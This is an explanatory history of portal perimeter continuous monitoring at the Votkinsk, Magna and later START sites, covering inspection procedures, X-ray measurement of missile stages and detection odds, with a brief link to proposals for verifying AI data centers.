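# Portal Perimeter Continuous Monitoring, from the Votkinsk Missile Plant to AI Data Centers

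## The missile ban and the decision to watch a factory gate

Portal perimeter continuous monitoring is a way of checking compliance with an arms agreement from outside a building. One state keeps inspectors or sensors at the gate of a site in another state around the clock and patrols the fence, usually without going in. The gate is the portal, through which all declared traffic must pass. The fence or wall is the perimeter, which inspectors check so that nothing bypasses the portal. The monitoring state is the inspecting party, and the state or company whose site it monitors is the host. The United States and the Soviet Union began using the method in 1988, at a missile plant in the Urals and a rocket-motor plant in Utah. Since 2023, researchers have proposed something similar for data centers full of AI chips.

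### What the treaty banned

The two portals operated under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on December 8, 1987. It took effect on June 1, 1988, and required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The history that accompanies the text in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987) traces the dispute to the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles with the SS-20. The SS-20 was mobile, carried three warheads, and had a range of 5,000 kilometers, enough to reach Western Europe from Soviet soil. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American missiles in Europe and to negotiate at the same time. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States withdrew from the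 treaty in 2019. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Trump's stated reason was that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated it.

The destruction of existing missiles was easier to verify than the ban on making new ones. Each side listed its missiles and their locations, so inspectors could visit the bases, compare what they found with the list, and later watch the missiles being destroyed. Article VI of the treaty also banned both sides from producing intermediate-range missiles, or the stages and launchers for them, with no end date. The lists were little help in verifying this ban, because each side had to satisfy itself that the other's factories were not making banned items for as long as the treaty lasted.

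Earlier arms treaties had relied on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other sensors that a state operates without the other side's help. Some negotiators preferred these to on-site inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* recalled in January 1988 that Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, had testified that he would choose them because inspections could raise ambiguities too. But satellites cannot show which missile is in a closed canister inside a closed railcar. Inspectors could find out, but the Soviet Union had refused for decades to admit them because, according to The American Conservative, it feared they would be spies.

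The INF Treaty let each side inspect the other's sites, but it exempted missile production facilities from both the initial inspections, which checked the lists each side had provided, and the short-notice inspections of later years. Inspectors could therefore monitor production only from the factory gate.

### Two missiles from one plant

The most important gate was at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant. Votkinsk was then a closed city of 100,000 people, about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. The plant had assembled three of the missiles the treaty banned, the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23. It also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile outside the treaty's range limits, and Soviet negotiators made clear that this work would continue.

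The SS-20 and SS-25 were hard to tell apart from the outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the inspections, says that the SS-25 had a similar first stage, a canister of similar size and weight, and a similar-looking railcar to carry it out of the plant. American officials worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

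A ban on anything that resembled an SS-20 would also have stopped the SS-25, so the negotiators wrote an exception. Each side could produce one type of ballistic missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided that none of its other stages resembled a banned missile's. Since the first stages looked alike, the second stages had to differ, so an inspector could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage.

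The difference was small. The SS-20 had two stages, with a second stage 2.87 meters long. The SS-25 had three, and its second stage was 3.07 meters long. Inspectors therefore had to find 20 centimeters, about 7 percent, inside a closed tube: the SS-20's launch canister was 19.32 meters long and 2.14 meters across. (The two lengths seem to cover only part of each stage. In the treaty's own data the SS-20's whole second stage is 4.60 meters long. The two governments specified 307 centimeters as the length of the *cylindrical* part of the SS-25's second stage in a 1989 agreement on procedures, the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The figure of 2.87 meters is presumably the matching measurement for the SS-20.)

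### The bargain over access

Soviet negotiators named Votkinsk as the plant to monitor. In Geneva they also proposed that American inspectors operate approved sensors there to weigh, measure and image any railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. After long negotiation, the two sides agreed that the United States could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at the plant, starting 30 days after the treaty took effect. For up to 13 years, the inspectors could watch the portal 24 hours a day, year-round, and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant.

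Within those limits, the inspectors could X-ray a canister as it left and, eight times a year, pick a missile and have its canister opened. A plant manager who meant to smuggle out an SS-20 could not know which canister they would choose. The Soviet side still kept the assembly of one of its most modern missiles out of American sight.

The United States had no equivalent plant to offer, because it was not assembling any missile with a look-alike stage. In that case, the treaty let the other side monitor an "agreed" former production plant, and it named Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, west of Salt Lake City. The plant began making rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles, in 1982. Production stopped in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.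 The Soviet Union chose the plant, according to that account, but the United States designated it, according to the chapter on the inspections themselves. Both may be accurate, since the treaty required the two sides to agree.

Soviet inspectors at Magna were therefore guarding against a restart, at a plant where no similar permitted missile complicated the task. They were there for reciprocity. Almost every right in the treaty applied to both sides, and a Soviet government that let Americans live beside a missile plant could point to its own officers beside an American one. The rule against entry suited the Americans too, because the Hercules complex around the monitored plant also made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles, according to a note in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history.

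The right to monitor could also lapse early. If, after the treaty's second year, neither side assembled a missile with a look-alike stage for 12 consecutive months, both would lose their portals, at Votkinsk and Magna. If assembly resumed, the right came back. The portal was needed because a smuggler could hide banned missiles among legitimate SS-25 shipments from Votkinsk, and without those shipments there would have been nothing to hide them among. Both portals lasted the full term. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) gives May 31, 2001 as the last day of INF monitoring at both plants.

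### What it means when nothing comes out

The method relies on the fact that a missile has no military use until it leaves the factory and reaches a launcher and a crew. If inspectors watch every way out and see no banned missile leave, that is evidence that the plant delivered none.

The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the inspectors were to notice a missile leaving the plant. If each SS-20 that went through the gate had an independent probability *p* of being detected, the chance of missing all *n* of them was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Many of the SS-20 bases in the treaty's data held nine missiles. Even if *p* were only one half, inspectors would miss all nine about once in 500 attempts, but they would miss a single missile half the time. Detecting no missiles at the portal is therefore far better evidence against a rebuilt missile force, which was what worried NATO, than against one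 stray missile.

The independence assumption is the weak point, though, because a gap in the fence or a disguise that fools the scanner will work nine times if it works once. Most of the rules the two governments wrote for Votkinsk were meant to prevent this kind of repeatable failure.

Some of these rules limited the ways in and out of the site. The host had to maintain an agreed boundary with one portal, containing at most one road and one rail line no more than 50 meters apart. The boundary could have up to two other exits, fitted with sensors; under the 1989 memorandum, Magna had two and Votkinsk had none. Aircraft could not land inside except in an emergency. On patrol, inspectors could only check that the fence was intact and that the host had not moved anything over or through it.

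The method also needs an object that an inspector can recognize. Size and weight ruled out most shipments, since few things that leave a factory are as long as a missile, and the second stage settled the remaining cases. But someone has to decide what counts as the object. The treaty's inspection protocol covered the SS-20's longest stage, the 8.58-meter first stage, as well as the whole missile. In the 1989 memorandum, the parties agreed that inspectors at Votkinsk would open only railcars and truck cargo sections of 14 meters or more, the length of an SS-20 without its front section. Inspectors measured anything shorter and let it through. In principle, a first stage traveling by itself could have left in a vehicle that the inspectors had agreed not to open. To use that stage, the Soviet Union would have needed to assemble missiles at an undeclared site, the arms control term for a place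 with relevant hardware that the host has not disclosed, and the inspectors at the gate could have done nothing about such a site.

Finally, the host has to present its cargo. Soviet officials had to declare large shipments before the shipments reached the portal, and state whether each contained a missile the size of an SS-20 or larger. If the inspectors found a container or covered object in a vehicle that was big enough to hold such a missile, the host had to show them that it did not contain one. In an agreed minute of May 12, 1988, in the Federation of American Scientists' collection of treaty documents, the Soviet side assured the American side that no shipment would leave whose size fell between that of an SS-20 without its front section and that of its canister. Relying on that assurance, the American side agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the canister. The 1989 rule on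 opening every vehicle of 14 meters or more reduced this reliance on the host's word. Even so, thirty inspectors outside a fence cannot force a railcar open. If a host refuses to show its cargo, they can report the refusal, and their government has to decide how to respond.

Article VI banned production, but portal monitoring could detect missiles only as they left the plant. The Soviet Union could have violated the treaty by building SS-20s at Votkinsk and storing them inside, and the Americans at the gate would not have known. The negotiators could accept this because the missiles would still have to pass through the portal before they could be deployed, which would give the United States warning. This argument holds for weapons that have to leave the factory before anyone can use them.

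AI hardware does not fit the Votkinsk model so easily. An accelerator is a chip, with the module that carries it, built for AI computation, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centers. A server is a computer that holds one or more accelerators, and servers sit in tall metal frames called racks. A sealed AI facility is a data center, or a single hall, whose hardware may enter or leave only through monitored openings. An accelerator does its work inside the building and never has to come out, so inspectors would need to watch what arrives as closely as what departs, and to know what was already inside when they started. Because accelerators are also much smaller than missiles, the comparison with Votkinsk raises the question of whether people at a loading dock can account for all the hardware in a building.

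## How inspectors monitored the exits at Votkinsk and Magna, 1988 to 1990

American inspectors began work at Votkinsk in early July 1988, using tape measures. The X-ray machine that Washington considered essential did not scan a missile there until March 1990, so for the first 20 months the inspectors judged most canisters from the outside. Both before and after the machine arrived, they measured the outside of every departing vehicle and looked inside only the long ones.

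### The compound outside the plant

Colonel Douglas Englund and 18 other inspectors joined an advance party of five who had been in Votkinsk since June 21. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes an American compound of about two and a half acres, 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit and beside the road and rail line from the plant. At first the team slept in a hotel in the city, and Soviet escorts took each shift 15 kilometers to the plant by bus. A duty officer and three inspectors watched the portal at any one time, and American policy was to work in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters were present whenever the inspectors measured something. The inspectors recorded the figures on forms that both sides had agreed on, and at the end of each month they compiled them into a report, with one original for each government.

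Most of the long-term inspectors were contractors. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to run its inspections. It wanted to keep the agency small, so the agency hired Hughes Technical Services Company to operate the Votkinsk site. Hughes could fill up to 23 of the 30 places, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the inspections. By mid-September 1988 it had sent civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs.

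All of them also took turns watching the traffic. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, described the routine in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Each inspector sat in a small metal building for 12 hours at a time, several times a week, by day or by night. Four people on duty around the clock add up to 672 hours of work a week, or about 22 hours for each of 30 residents, before anyone walks the fence or repairs a camera. The residents had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound. Soviet officials often refused, and when they agreed they sent an escort. (This did not keep the two sides entirely apart: according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, at least half a dozen marriages came out of the site.)

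The plant's perimeter was 4.7 kilometers long, roughly an hour's walk, and the inspectors patrolled it from their first day. But the two governments' memorandum of December 21, 1989, required them to tell the plant before each patrol, so a patrol could not surprise anyone. The patrols still made sense because moving a missile at least 14 meters long over or through a fence would probably damage the fence or leave tracks.

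During the first winter the inspectors and Soviet engineers dug trenches, poured foundations and laid cables, and by June 1989 most of the monitoring equipment was in use, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Wire loops in the ground detected approaching vehicles, and the inspectors used traffic lights and semaphore gates to admit road vehicles one at a time. An infrared profiler measured each vehicle as it passed between paired lights and sensors along both sides of the track and the road. If the profiler broke down, the inspectors went back to measuring by hand. The two governments had to agree on what each camera could see. The computers were Zenith and IBM models with floppy-disk drives.

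The treaty also allowed data authentication devices, which show whether anyone has altered a sensor's readings on the way to the inspectors. The memorandum postponed these until the two sides could agree on a design. The inspectors could manage without them because they worked near their own equipment and could check a camera's view of the road by walking out to look.

### One railcar, from notice to release

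The memorandum, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, sets out the steps for a railcar leaving Votkinsk with an SS-25 once the X-ray machine was working. At least 30 minutes before the car reached the portal, plant officials told the inspectors when to expect it and whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. The inspectors checked that no other vehicle was in the area, closed the outer gates, and opened the gate in front of the plant's main gate. The car then rolled past the infrared profiler at no more than 10 kilometers an hour.

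Vehicles under the 14-meter limit could leave at once. Inspectors looked inside any longer vehicle for which plant officials had not declared a missile, and let it go if they saw nothing big enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage.

The treaty's inspection protocol would also have exempted long vehicles that were too light to carry a missile. In the 1989 memorandum, the two sides agreed to open every long vehicle instead of using scales at the portal. This gave inspectors more vehicles to check but avoided disputes over the scales. Either government could end the arrangement with six months' notice, and weighing would then begin once they had agreed on the scales.

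Inspecting a declared missile took longer. Plant staff opened the six-axle railcar, and the inspectors climbed in to measure the length and diameter of the launch canister. Justin Lifflander, an inspector at the site, wrote in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they "shimmied along the canister." Two soldiers with Kalashnikov rifles accompanied every missile. When the inspectors had finished, plant staff closed the car and moved it to the X-ray building.

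If the X-ray image showed the second stage of an SS-25, the inspectors could let the car go or use one of the eight canister openings they were allowed each year. Under the protocol in the U.S. Department of State's treaty text, plant staff opened the front end of the canister, and the inspectors measured the length and diameter of the missile's stages with the missile still inside. At the end of 1989, the two governments still had not agreed on an instrument for measuring the second stage inside an open canister.

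Under the memorandum, a railcar could also leave through the portal, turn around outside and go back in without an inspection, as long as two inspectors stayed with it the whole time and nobody unloaded anything. Without this rule, the plant would have had to put the car through the whole inspection procedure just to turn it around, or the inspectors would have had to trust that it was still full when it came back.

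### Smaller objects and more traffic at Magna

The first Soviet team, 22 people under Colonel Anatoly Samarin, reached Utah on July 2, 1988, and delayed monitoring until July 5 because of the July 4 holiday. The Hercules Corporation had built a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres of a working rocket-motor plant. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week.

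The Soviet inspectors were looking for something much smaller than an SS-20. The longest stage of the Pershing II, its first, was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across, so an ordinary truck could carry it. Any vehicle large enough to hold one had to leave by a single portal road, where the inspectors measured it with a tape measure and a fixed rod. Smaller vehicles could also use two other exits. In the 1989 memorandum, the two governments cut the length limit to 3.25 meters so that inspectors could look inside more vehicles.

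The equipment at Magna was simpler than at Votkinsk. In late July 1988 the Soviet Union flew in a prefabricated building in four modules, and by mid-October the inspectors were watching the portal from it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the two other exits the Soviet side could install infrared sensors that compared each vehicle's length and height with preset limits and sent a signal if it exceeded them. The Soviet government chose not to install an X-ray machine. In exchange, the memorandum let its inspectors look directly at every missile stage of 3.25 meters or more that left the plant, and measure it. The Americans at Votkinsk could do this with only eight missiles a year. Measuring was enough at Magna because there was no look-alike missile to rule out.

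The Soviet inspectors did not measure everything that left Magna, though. Passenger cars and minibuses were exempt at the two smaller exits. For safety reasons, the inspectors could measure each type of truck that carried nitroglycerin or other explosives only once. After that, they only had to recognize the type, and the truck drove past without stopping if the host had given 30 minutes' notice. Forklifts with cargo also left on 30 minutes' notice. These exceptions were reasonable at a rocket-motor plant, but each gave the host a kind of vehicle that the inspectors had agreed not to examine closely.

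In this respect, Magna was more like an ordinary industrial site than Votkinsk was. As the object gets smaller, more vehicles can carry it, and the inspecting party has to open more of them or accept more exceptions. From the start, the 14-meter limit at Votkinsk excluded most trucks from inspection.

Because the arrangements were reciprocal, a dispute about housing or equipment at one site could lead to a dispute at the other. Englund and George Connell, who took turns commanding the Votkinsk site, often flew to Magna on their trips home because Soviet officials kept raising the treatment of Soviet inspectors there. In April 1989, those inspectors moved into a $1.6 million apartment complex in West Jordan, Utah, with a swimming pool and a tennis court.

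### How CargoScan measured the second stage

The American inspectors at Votkinsk could not tell which missile was inside a canister by measuring it. For the same problem at Soviet missile bases, the 1989 memorandum provided for radiation detectors. Inspectors would take neutron readings around a closed canister and compare them with readings from a known SS-25. If any reading differed by more than 50 percent, Soviet officials had to open the canister. This method could not work at Votkinsk because it depended on the warheads, which were not yet on the missiles when they left the plant.

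At Votkinsk the Americans relied on CargoScan, an X-ray system that Bechtel National supplied. A linear accelerator produced X-rays of up to 9 million electron volts, enough to pass through a railcar, a canister and part of a rocket motor. The X-rays formed a thin vertical sheet, about a centimeter wide where it met the side of the railcar. A cable mechanism pulled the car through the sheet at 15 to 18 centimeters a second, and detectors on the far side built up the image one narrow column at a time.

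Each pixel in the image represented 7.2 millimeters along the middle of the car. The 20-centimeter difference between the two missiles' second stages was therefore about 28 pixels, enough to allow for some blurring at the edges.

A full image would have shown American engineers a good deal about the design of the newest Soviet mobile missile, so the memorandum limited the X-ray to what the inspectors needed for the measurement. They could scan the 3.07-meter cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other, for a total of 3.39 meters. This took roughly 20 seconds at the agreed speed. A band 1.39 meters high along the missile's center line had to stay out of the image, which left one strip along the top of the stage and another along the bottom.

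The strips left out most of the inside of the motor but showed enough for the inspectors to determine the stage's length and diameter. The motor casing was a cylinder with curved ends, and the memorandum guaranteed that the image would include the four points, two at each end of the stage, where those curves met the edges of the hidden band. The inspectors could calculate the length from these points and the ends of the cylinder, and the diameter from the top and bottom edges of the casing.

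Both sides could check that the scan stayed within its limits. Plant staff marked the ends of the permitted zone on the outside of the railcar, and the inspectors switched the beam on at one mark and off at the other. Plant staff also attached radiation detectors to the car, some inside the zone and some outside it, and both sides read them afterwards. If the scan had covered too much, the inspectors had to erase the image while Soviet officials watched, and start again. If it had gone well, an inspector and a Soviet escort each signed two paper copies of the image for the monthly report.

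The memorandum also let a missile leave without a scan if the machine broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, but the monthly report had to explain why. The missile had to wait if the host or an event outside anyone's control had caused the fault. This rule prevented the United States from using a broken machine to hold up Soviet deliveries, and the plant had nothing to gain from breaking one. The rule did not cover the first problem that came up, when the Americans considered the machine ready and the Soviet side did not.

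### The dispute of March 1990

Soviet officials had known about CargoScan since at least April 1988, when a delegation examined a full-scale model in Albuquerque, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But they could still delay it at several points. In June 1989, according to the federation's history, they had yet to approve the technical documents and finish the building, and they would also have to approve the equipment and operating procedures after the Americans tested the machine. Most of the system was in place by mid-November. The accelerator was installed in January 1990, and American experts tested it and declared it ready.

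By then the delay had become a political problem in Washington. Lifflander recalled that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited it to argue that no one could verify such agreements.

In late February, Soviet officials objected to how the inspectors would store images on magnetic tape, to the procedures for operating the machine jointly, and to the X-ray safety rules. Lifflander remembered that the underlying worries were how a powerful X-ray might affect the missile's solid fuel and what it might reveal about the design. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each objection. He argued that the treaty and the memorandum already authorized the machine, but the Soviet side disagreed.

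On Thursday, March 1, plant officials declared a missile, and the railcar came out through the gate. The inspectors measured it and its canister by hand as usual. When Peterson asked for a scan, the Soviet side would not move the car to the scanner. Neither side wanted to force the issue that day, so they agreed to put the car in the heated inspection building in the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it while the two governments talked.

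It stayed there for eight days. Lifflander described a joint watch in which the Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and threw a foam football around with the Americans. He denied a report by two Washington Post columnists that the guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors, pointing out that the guards carried rifles. Meanwhile, the Soviet Defense Ministry was fining the plant's managers for late delivery. The managers told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked them, half-jokingly, to help pay.

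On the evening of Friday, March 9, plant officials announced that the car would leave immediately and that other missiles would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its right under the treaty to image the missile. He ordered photographs and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages. An SS-20 had two, so this was good evidence that the missile was an SS-25, even without a measurement of the second stage. The car left that night. Two more missile cars left the same day, after the inspectors checked them by hand and objected to the missing scans.

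The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* put the three departures on Saturday, a day later than the inspection history does. The two accounts agree on the number of cars and the lack of scans, and neither mentions anyone opening the second and third canisters. If no one did, the inspectors knew only the outside dimensions of those two, which were not enough to rule out an SS-20. They could have asked to see inside them as well, if they had not used all the openings they were allowed that year.

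The following week Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, George Look for the United States and Lev Kokurin for the Soviet Union, and the delegations spent five days reviewing the procedures and the machine. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning every missile car that left.

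Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Peterson said at the time that it had denied the United States a right. Lifflander wrote 25 years later that the United States classed the incident as an "ambiguity" and not a violation. The memorandum gives some support to the Soviet request for more time, though not to the decision to send missiles out. It allowed up to three months after the machine's installation to test the detectors that would show where the X-rays had gone. It also left the two sides to agree, when they installed the machine, on how to judge whether it was working properly. The Soviet side cared about such details, and the negotiators had left them for people on site to settle when the machine was finished and a missile was due for delivery.

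### What eight openings a year could catch

Until the end of March 1990, the inspectors could identify the missile in a canister only by having the canister opened. They were allowed eight openings a year, and under the memorandum each year began on June 1.

How likely were eight openings to expose a smuggler? Suppose *N* missiles leave in a year, *k* of them are SS-20s in SS-25 canisters, and the inspectors open *n* canisters at random. The probability that they miss every SS-20 is

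P(miss) = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* objects from *a*.

If 10 of the 80 missiles are SS-20s, the first canister holds a permitted missile with probability 70/80. If it does, the second holds one with probability 69/79, and so on down to 63/73 for the eighth. The probability that all eight hold permitted missiles is the product of these fractions, about 0.33, so the inspectors have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one SS-20. If only one of the 80 is an SS-20, their chance of finding it is 8/80, or 10 percent.

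| SS-20s among the missiles leaving in a year | Chance of finding one if 80 leave | Chance of finding one if 40 leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% |
| 10 | 67% | 92% |
| 20 | 91% | over 99% |

The totals of 80 and 40 are assumptions. The treaty required the inspectors to report each month how many missile-carrying vehicles had left, and those counts would replace the assumed totals. The three cars of March 9, 1990 are a poor guide to normal output because the dispute had bunched them together. Whatever the actual totals, a plant that ships fewer permitted missiles has fewer canisters in which to hide a banned one.

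These odds improve if the cheating continues. A plant that hid 10 SS-20s among 80 missiles two years running would have an 11 percent chance of escaping detection both times. One that hid a single SS-20 every year for the full 13 years would be caught about three times in four. Greater certainty within a single year would have required many more openings. Inspectors would have needed to open 20 of the 80 canisters for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 10 SS-20s, and 76 for the same chance of finding a single one.

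Random openings could expose a disguise that got past the scanner, because an inspector could look inside the canister and count the stages.

Choosing canisters was harder in practice than in the formula. The inspectors did not know how many missiles would leave before the following June, so they could not select eight at random at the start of the year and had to decide about each car as it came out. If they used their eighth opening in January, the plant's managers would know that no one could look inside another canister until June 1. An inspector could avoid this by keeping one opening in reserve, but an unused opening could not detect a violation. Peterson asked for the March 9 opening because of a dispute, and if it counted against the quota, he had one fewer to use at random.

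Once CargoScan was working, the inspectors had a measurement of nearly every missile, and the openings became a check on the scanner. A single SS-20 hidden among 80 missiles would have had a 90 percent chance of getting out if the inspectors had relied on openings alone. To get one past the scanner, the plant would have had to make a second stage look 20 centimeters longer in an X-ray, or the scanner would have had to break down for more than four hours on the day the missile left.

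### What the portals found by 2001

INF monitoring ended in May 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a different treaty. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* does not report any banned missile leaving Votkinsk or Magna. It also gives no count of missile cars, scans or openings, so an outsider cannot calculate how strong the result is for any particular year. According to the inspection history, monitoring in the first three years developed as the negotiators had envisioned, with the CargoScan dispute as the one major exception.

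The finding is much stronger for the years after March 1990 than for those before. In the first 20 months, an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would have left the plant undetected unless the inspectors happened to choose it. After that, the Soviet side would have had to defeat the scanner as well.

The inspectors had designed the Votkinsk portal around the SS-20, but the other two banned missiles from the plant, the SS-12 and the SS-23, were much shorter. The SS-23's stage was 4.56 meters long and the SS-12's first stage 4.38 meters, according to the agreed minute of May 1988 in the Federation of American Scientists' collection. Either would have fitted in a truck that the inspectors had agreed not to open. They would have looked inside a longer vehicle, but they had no right to inspect the contents of a crate too small for the SS-20's longest stage. At Magna, where the limit was 3.25 meters, an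 object as long as either stage would have required inspection if it was also thick enough.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* describes an arrangement in which each side could watch the gates of only one missile production facility. The treaty's wording was a little broader, covering any plant that assembled a missile with a look-alike stage, but a plant qualified only if the inspecting party knew about it. The record at Votkinsk would have been the same even if the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at an undeclared site.

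The inspectors also had no information about anything that had left Votkinsk before they started counting in July 1988, so they could not help settle a dispute that arose in March 1990. A week before the news of the unscanned railcars, it came out that East Germany had been secretly holding 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type that Votkinsk had assembled. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect and so had no duty to declare or destroy them. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the administration was not satisfied with the explanation.

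## Factory-gate monitoring under the START treaty and why it ended

The Americans who remained at Votkinsk after May 2001 worked under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on July 31, 1991. START permitted a limited number of intercontinental missiles, so the task at the gate changed from making sure that no SS-20 came out to counting the permitted missiles that did.

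### Counting missiles that move

Satellites can count missile silos, but a missile on a truck or a train has no fixed position, and a state can also build spares and store them in a warehouse. START therefore limited each side to 250 mobile intercontinental missiles that were not on launchers. To check that limit, each government needed to know how many the other was making. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives this as the purpose of the portals.

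The bookkeeping was simple in principle:

*stock now = stock at the start + missiles leaving the plants − missiles destroyed − missiles fired in tests*

If a country declared 300 mobile missiles at the start, shipped 25 more from the factory, destroyed 15 and fired 4, it should have had 306. The count of 25 came from portal monitoring. Other inspections checked the starting stock and the destruction of old missiles.

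START also required a serial number on every mobile missile. Annex 6 of the inspection protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, calls this a unique identifier, a production number that was never repeated and that the host applied with its own technology. The host gave the Americans the number before a new missile left the plant. They could read it on the canister at the gate, and inspectors could read it again at a base or when the host destroyed the missile. Tracking individually identified objects this way is called item accountancy.

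Serial numbers gave inspectors a chance of detecting a missile from an undeclared factory, which was not possible with the INF portal. If inspectors found a missile at a base and its serial number was on no list, the host had to explain where it came from. A host could try to avoid this by giving two missiles the same number. Inspectors would then have had to see both missiles to detect the duplication, and they rarely saw the whole force at once. After a dispersal exercise, for example, they could visit up to 40 percent of the bases that had taken part. If ten bases took part and inspectors visited four at random, their chance of reaching both bases that held the duplicates was 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 percent. Inspectors would not have found a missile that was kept away from declared bases.

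### Votkinsk, Pavlograd and Promontory

START named three plants for continuous monitoring. The United States could monitor Votkinsk, which assembled the SS-25 and later the SS-27, and Pavlograd, which assembled the SS-24. Pavlograd was in Ukraine, which had become independent by the time the treaty took effect on December 5, 1994. Russia could monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, but not the plant at Magna. Workers at Promontory assembled the first stage of the Peacekeeper, a silo-based missile that the treaty treated as mobile for monitoring purposes.

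| Plant | Start of START monitoring | End of monitoring or of the right to it |
|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, Russia | January 1995 | December 5, 2009 |
| Pavlograd, Ukraine | January 1995 | May 31, 1995 |
| Promontory, Utah | No opening recorded | April 27, 2001 |

All of these dates except the 2009 one come from DTRA. It describes Promontory as a site where a portal "was to be located" and mentions no Russian team there. Monitoring at Pavlograd lasted less than five months. DTRA attributes the closure to an agreement between the United States and Ukraine, and the date also matches the one that the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* set for any plant that had stopped production before the end of May 1994. At other plants, monitoring could continue for up to a year after the host announced that production had stopped. Under this rule, Russia's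 right to monitor Promontory ended a year after the United States announced that it had finished making Peacekeepers.

The two treaties overlapped at Votkinsk for more than six years. START kept the INF limit of 30 residents and called them "monitors" to distinguish them from inspectors on short visits. The host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject an inspector only if that person had been indicted, convicted or previously expelled. According to the American commentary, monitors were the greater counterintelligence concern because they stayed longer and moved around more freely.

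### What was big enough to check

A portal that counts missiles needs a rule for which objects to ignore. For Votkinsk, the U.S. State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* gives a cylinder 17.46 meters long and 1.76 meters across, based on the missile that the Americans called the SS-27. For Promontory, the cylinder was 8.4 meters long and 2.3 meters across, because the Peacekeeper traveled in stages and inspectors counted its first stage.

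The negotiators built two margins into these figures. For a missile in a canister, the cylinder's length and diameter were 90 percent of those of the shortest canister that could hold the missile without its front section. An object counted as large enough if each of its dimensions was at least 97 percent of the cylinder's. At Votkinsk, the working limit was therefore about 16.9 meters long and 1.7 meters in diameter.

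The INF limit at the same gate had been 14 meters. When INF monitoring ended in 2001, the Americans lost the right to look inside vehicles between 14 and 16.9 meters long. They also lost the X-ray machine and the eight canister openings a year. The ban on the SS-20 remained in force for another 18 years, but an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister could now have left Votkinsk counted as a permitted missile.

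As under INF, a first stage traveling alone was too short for inspectors to stop at Votkinsk. To address the risk that other plants might secretly assemble missiles, START allowed short-notice inspections of those plants. The size limit for the SS-27 in those inspections was 6.9 meters by 1.86, close to the size of a first stage. But the inspections covered only plants on a list both sides had agreed on.

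### What the host had to show

Under the INF Treaty, the danger was that the plant would declare an SS-25 but ship an SS-20. Under START, each declared missile counted toward the host's limit, so a plant that wanted to avoid the count had to pass a missile off as something else. START's rules therefore provided for closer inspection of large cargo that supposedly contained no missile.

Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* (Annex 5 of the protocol), the host gave 30 minutes' notice of any large cargo and said whether it held a missile, as it had under INF. If there was a missile, the host's escort put the number and type in writing. The monitors looked into the vehicle, read the serial number, and measured the canister at places the escort chose. If the measurements matched the declared type, the monitors had no right to examine the canister further.

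If a large vehicle supposedly held no missile, the escort had to prove this to the monitors' satisfaction but could choose how. The monitors might measure the cargo space or its doors to see whether a missile could fit inside, or they might weigh the vehicle. If neither method settled the question, they could look inside from a spot with a view of the whole interior. If they found a container there, they checked that too, and the host might have to open or unload it. To show that a launch canister was empty, the host could remove an end cap and let the monitors look in.

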